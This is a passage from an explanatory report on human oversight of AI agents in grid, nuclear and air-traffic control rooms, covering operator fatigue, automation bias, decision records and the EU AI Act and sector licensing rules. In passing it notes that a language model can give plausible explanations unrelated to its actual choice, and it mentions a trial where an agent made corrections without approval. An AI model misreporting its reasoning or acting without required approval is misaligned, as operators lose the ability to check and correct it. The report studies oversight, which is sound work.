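| The operator has one minute to decide instead of 15 | Less for the operator, more for whoever required an approval in so little time |
| It is 10 a.m. and the operator has slept well | More for the operator |
| The operator asked for relief at 2 a.m. and nobody was available | Less for the operator, more for the company |
| A colleague took the call at 3:20 and didn't log it | Almost none for the operator, more for the colleague |
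| The display labels the limit "tonight's log not checked" | More for the operator, less for the integrator |

Fatigue, like drunkenness, isn't an automatic excuse, because people can be responsible for getting into that state. If the operator had spent the day at a second job, the operator would be partly responsible for being tired. But the company wrote the roster, and even an afternoon nap wouldn't have made the operator fully alert at 4 a.m.

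The information available to an operator can matter more than fatigue. The Zurich controller had been off duty for 22 hours before his shift and was less than four hours into it. He mainly lacked information. He didn't know that the visual warning was off, and the phones Karlsruhe could have used to warn him weren't working. The grid operator has the opposite problem. The right number is in the log, in the operator's own handwriting, but nine hours into a night shift the operator may not think to look.

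After an accident, everybody knows which number mattered, so the operator's mistake looks more obvious than it was. Simulator tests with planted errors could correct for this. If six out of ten colleagues missed a similar error at 4 a.m., the operator's miss would be evidence more about the job than about the person. If all ten caught it, the miss would be harder to excuse. The company should collect these results before an accident, because testers who know what went wrong will find it hard to design a fair test.

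### What the record has to contain

Investigators can only make these distinctions if they can reconstruct the decision, which most utilities couldn't do for an AI system, according to Wilden's expert. For the 4 a.m. redispatch, investigators would need a record of:

- **The agent's inputs.** Each figure needs its source and age, and the record should list relevant sources that the agent didn't read, such as the log.
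- **The agent's steps.** These include the version of the model, its instructions, each tool it used and the results. The agent's own explanation is no substitute, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice.
- **The display.** A copy of the screen as the operator saw it would show whether the 450 MW limit was visible or hidden behind a menu.
- **The operator's situation.** Investigators need to know about other alarms and calls, how long the operator had been on shift and who else was available.
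- **The response and its result.** This means the time, any reason the operator gave, the instructions that actually went to the power stations and the flows that followed.
- **Earlier decisions.** Somebody chose the roster and decided not to connect the log. Without the minutes and emails behind those choices, the record will lead only to the operator.

The Überlingen investigation shows how missing records can make it hard to establish what went wrong. The BFU had cockpit voice recordings, radio calls and radar data, but no recording of the background sound in the Zurich control room. An audible collision warning went off there 32 seconds before the crash, but nobody present heard it. Technical checks found no malfunction. The system manager was supposed to switch the warning on each night, but the system didn't record whether it was on, and the only evidence was a tick on a daily checklist.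 The BFU recommended that control centres record the sound around controllers' workstations, as aircraft do in the cockpit.

An approval click is much like that tick. Even with a single-use token, it shows only that somebody with the right login accepted a particular proposal at 4:06. The entry would be the same whether or not the operator was alert and careful, saw the limit, remembered the phone call, had time to check or felt free to refuse.

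The time between the prompt and the click is slightly better evidence. Four seconds is too short for a proper check, but four minutes could mean the operator read the log or was on the phone. Asking the operator to enter the second line's limit from a source other than the agent would reveal more, since an entry of 400 MW would expose the conflict before the redispatch went ahead. This would take time, so a company should keep it for actions that could do serious harm.

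A record of consent can be accurate and still mislead. A log of the telephone work in Zurich could have accurately recorded that the controller approved the disconnection, while omitting that he had refused a few minutes earlier and changed his mind after a colleague told him a backup was available.

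## What do laws and regulators require?

Most laws and guidance on AI in control rooms require a company to put a qualified person in charge of the system, but few require it to show that this person catches the system's errors. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they won't apply to control rooms until December 2027 at the earliest. For now, the firmest duties come from older rules for licensing or certifying operators. The tests under those rules mostly cover how operators handle faults in the plant or grid, rather than faults in an AI agent.

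### When is an agent a safety component?

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them.

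The Omnibus also excludes AI that companies use solely for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency, convenience or automation. Under the next paragraph of the law, however, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. The provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) decides what the system's purpose is, but this rule mostly prevents it from using the exclusion by describing a redispatch agent as an efficiency tool.

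The European Commission's draft guidelines on these categories are narrower. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that a system is high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. The company using it must also be a "critical entity", a status governments give to providers of essential services. So the same agent could be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small local one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

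The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page are hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies on a power grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or grid stability, but not if it detects anomalies "so that they are checked by the human operator". Yet an operator might use the same screen for both. A tool that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage is also not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several, it can't act by itself, and a false warning doesn't cause an outage.

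On this reasoning, an agent that only advises the grid operator at 4 a.m. would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. The rules would probably cover an agent that changes the output of power stations by itself, since a wrong action could overload a line. An agent that needs the operator's approval is the hardest to classify. It can't act until the operator clicks, but the click may be a weak safeguard if the operator has approved the last 300 proposals without finding a fault.

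The Commission assumes that a person will stop bad advice from doing harm. But the airline pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning were also using a system that could only warn them.

The Act covers other control rooms in different ways, or not at all. The infrastructure list doesn't mention refining or chemicals, so an agent like the one at Ruwais would be high-risk in a European plant only if it were, for example, a safety component of regulated pressure equipment. The Act's oversight articles don't apply directly to air traffic control. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*, in force since 27 July 2026, they apply to aviation through the sector's own rules. Under the Omnibus, those rules are expected to incorporate requirements matching Articles 8 to 15, which include the article on designing systems for oversight but not the one on the people who oversee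 them.

### Designing for oversight and assigning it

Article 14 mainly regulates design, requiring providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the wording that activeMind.legal reproduces, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it, detect anomalies and "remain aware" of automation bias. The rest of the article covers interpreting the output, overriding it and stopping the system safely.

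Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations. However, the Commission's examples for electricity grids mostly leave such systems outside the high-risk rules.

Making operators aware of the bias may not achieve much even where the article applies, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that telling people to verify advice doesn't reliably prevent it. An operator could still approve the 75 MW redispatch even if the provider had mentioned the bias in the manual and supplied a working reject button. A regulator might do better to rely on the duty to let people detect anomalies. It could argue that a display with no source or date for the 450 MW limit doesn't meet that duty.

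*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. In a control room, the context includes the roster, the number of requests and the operator's other work, all of which the employer controls.

Article 26 covers the employer as the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. An operator who has been awake for 21 hours may still have the required competence, training and authority. The article doesn't mention fatigue or define support, which could mean a rested colleague or a second check.

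The article also requires deployers to ensure that input data under their control is relevant and sufficiently representative. That wording suits software for ranking job applicants better than it suits a ratings database, where the problem is whether a number is up to date. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which would help investigators reconstruct the redispatch.

The EU AI Act requires two people to check a result separately only when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data. It does not require a second person to check a power grid redispatch, even one that could black out a town.

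A grid company that turns a general-purpose assistant into a high-risk redispatch agent also takes on the provider's duties, because the Act treats it as the provider of the new system. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then tell the company about known limitations and ways the system can fail, unless that provider had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Model developers therefore have a good reason to say so in their terms, and a grid company that ignored such a term would have to find the weaknesses itself.

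### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due in August 2026. The Omnibus left the text of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but postponed both.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to promote staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, but not those for high-risk systems |
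| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for critical infrastructure, including Articles 14 and 26 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

So in December 2026 the Act doesn't yet oblige a grid company to meet either article. The company does have to support its staff's "AI literacy", but the Omnibus has weakened that duty. Companies used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of knowledge. Now they must take measures to support its development, but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A short course would probably be enough, even if it didn't make operators better at finding errors.

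Some systems may never have to comply with the high-risk rules. A system already on the market before the deadline is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sold one copy of a grid agent in November 2027 could keep selling identical copies after the deadline. Replacing the language model inside the agent might count as a significant change. The exemption therefore gives companies a reason to install agents early and delay major improvements.

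The EU explained the delay by saying that companies were waiting for technical standards and for governments to set up enforcement authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management at companies that provide AI systems, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

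In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the Omnibus from the other side, arguing that the demands on high-risk systems are excessive, the changes are mostly cosmetic, and the EU has delayed the law without fixing it. But the delay has a practical effect on control rooms. For at least 16 more months, the Act will not require them to appoint a competent overseer.

### People with licences

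Sector rules tie authority to particular people more firmly than the AI Act does. In North America, NERC requires grid companies to fill their real-time operating positions with certified operators, who have passed an exam and must keep up their training. Companies must also verify, at least once, that their operators can perform each reliability task they are assigned. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, which leaves little room for an AI agent to give one in its own right.

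NERC's standards let relays, automatic generation control and remedial action schemes act without human intervention. Before a company adds a remedial action scheme, the regional reliability coordinator must review it, and the company must then test it periodically. An agent that redispatched power by itself might not fit the definition of such a scheme, because its response isn't fixed in advance. It could then go into service without the review that much simpler schemes have to pass.

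US nuclear rules are stricter. Only licensed operators, or trainees under their direction, may manipulate the controls that directly affect a reactor's power, and a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the plant is running. Anyone using other equipment that may affect the power needs a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. Automatic systems can shut the reactor down without an operator's consent, and the approved design can include automatic control. An agent that adjusted the boron concentration would have to fit within that design, because the NRC can license only people as operators, not software.

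The training that reactor operators need to keep their licences current also covers malfunctions of automatic control systems. This training is closer to supervising an agent than anything in Article 26, though a failed control system is usually easier to notice than an agent's correct calculation from an outdated number.

European air traffic controllers need a licence and an endorsement for the unit where they work. The endorsement lasts at most three years before they must show their competence again. Controllers who doubt that they can work safely must stop and tell their employer. This makes them partly responsible for managing their own fatigue, alongside the employer's limits on working hours.

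European aviation law is also unusually clear about what happens when a person and a machine disagree. If the collision avoidance system tells a pilot to climb while the controller says to descend, the pilot must follow the system unless that would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilot reports the system's instruction, the controller must not try to change the flight path, and is no longer responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from others that the manoeuvre affects, until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The rules in force at the time of the 2002 Überlingen collision were partly contradictory on this point. The AI Act lets an overseer override a system, but has no comparable rule about who is responsible when the two disagree.

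This solution works because a collision warning concerns one narrow danger and leaves only seconds to act. It would be a bad model for the redispatch at 4 a.m., where the operator has 15 minutes and may have information that the agent lacks.

### Guidance on AI

NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations in November 2024. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, the paper noted both the rush of new AI products and the growing complexity of the grid. The white paper isn't binding, and NERC doesn't appear to have followed it with a mandatory standard on AI. ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as decision support that gives operators insights and recommendations. ERCOT isn't a regulator, so its description of how it expects to use AI isn't a legal requirement.

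In 2026, New York auditors warned about utilities' dependency on AI. The warning may prompt a utility to examine its practice more closely, but it doesn't by itself require the utility to find out how many of the software's errors its operators catch.

Aviation has more specific guidance. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorted machine learning systems by how much authority they leave to people. At level 1, the system helps a person analyse or decide. In the lower half of level 2, it carries out actions under a person's direction. In the upper half, it decides and acts while a person supervises and can take over. Project Bluebird's Hawk would fall roughly in the upper half if it directed real aircraft while a controller watched. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards bringing the AI Act's requirements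 into aviation.

In 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on considerations for AI. They advise scrutinizing a system more closely the more autonomy it has and the more serious its failure would be. By that measure, a tool that drafts the shift log needs much less review than one that recommends changes in reactor power.

Cybersecurity agencies have given more direct advice. In December 2025, the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several others published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance covering the systems that control physical equipment. They recommend keeping people in the loop for important decisions and advise against using language models to make safety decisions. The trial at Ruwais, where an agent made corrections without approval, appears to conflict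 with the first recommendation unless the corrections were minor.

### Evidence or an assignment?

The rules differ on whether an organisation can comply by having a trained, certified overseer on every shift, even if it doesn't know how many errors the overseers miss.

| Rule | What the organisation must show | Does it have to show that people catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | It has assigned competent, trained people with authority and support | Not explicitly |
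| AI Act, Article 14 | People can oversee the system effectively | Perhaps, depending on how regulators read "effectively" |
| NERC standards | Operators are certified and can perform their tasks | For grid tasks, not for an agent's mistakes |
| US nuclear rules | Operators pass regular tests, and crews can run the plant from a new control room | For plant faults and some failures of automation |
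| European controller licensing | Controllers are competent at their unit | For traffic, not for an agent's mistakes |
| Voluntary AI guidance | Nothing | No |

In the AI Act, Article 9 on risk management comes closest to requiring evidence that human oversight works. Providers must test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they define in advance, and the tests must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight in Article 14. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a provider has to test oversight with real people. But a provider could argue that it has tested the stop button and the display, and that the customer is responsible for how well its night shift performs.

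The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams required to document human oversight under Article 26 tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

Nuclear regulation is the best existing model. When the NRC reviews the design of a new control room, its guidance calls for trials in which crews work through realistic scenarios in a simulator, including some where instruments or displays fail. The reviewers look at how the people and the equipment perform together, so good training can't make up for a display that misleads everyone. Such a trial could easily include a scenario where an AI agent has outdated data. But a plant that adds advisory software to an existing control room might not face the same review, because the NRC lets plants make many changes without its prior approval.

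Regulators have reasons to prefer flexible duties. Article 14 has to cover exam scoring and border control as well as power grids, and no single detection rate would suit them all. Article 26 therefore lets deployers organise their own staff and resources. In the Omnibus, the EU argues that strict duties on AI literacy wouldn't suit every kind of organisation and would burden small ones most. A fixed target could also do harm in a control room if operators learned to pass the test, or rejected good proposals to protect their scores.

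Critics reply that a duty nobody can measure is easy to meet on paper. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economics researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea", as though having a person check the AI removed the need to worry about it. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, argues that the person needs a real role in overseeing the AI. Green's proposal would make that a legal requirement by having agencies show that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

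The two sides are closer than they seem, because a regulator can require a measurement without setting the pass mark. A grid company could set its own target for how many planted errors its operators should catch, explain why it suits the risk, and give the regulator the results, with night shifts reported separately. Small companies could share a simulator and a set of scenarios. This would cost more than producing an organisational chart, so it makes sense for agents that can change power flows, but not for every tool that drafts log entries.

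The EU could add something like this without amending the Act again. It could use the guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 that the Omnibus requires the Commission to issue, or the standards on high-risk systems, which are mostly unfinished. The Act presumes that a system built to a published standard meets the corresponding requirement, so if a standard on oversight requires only a trained person and a stop button, most providers will supply exactly that. The standards bodies have also attracted criticism for how they work. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published by the European Ombudsman on 27 November, calls for more openness about how the standards are written.
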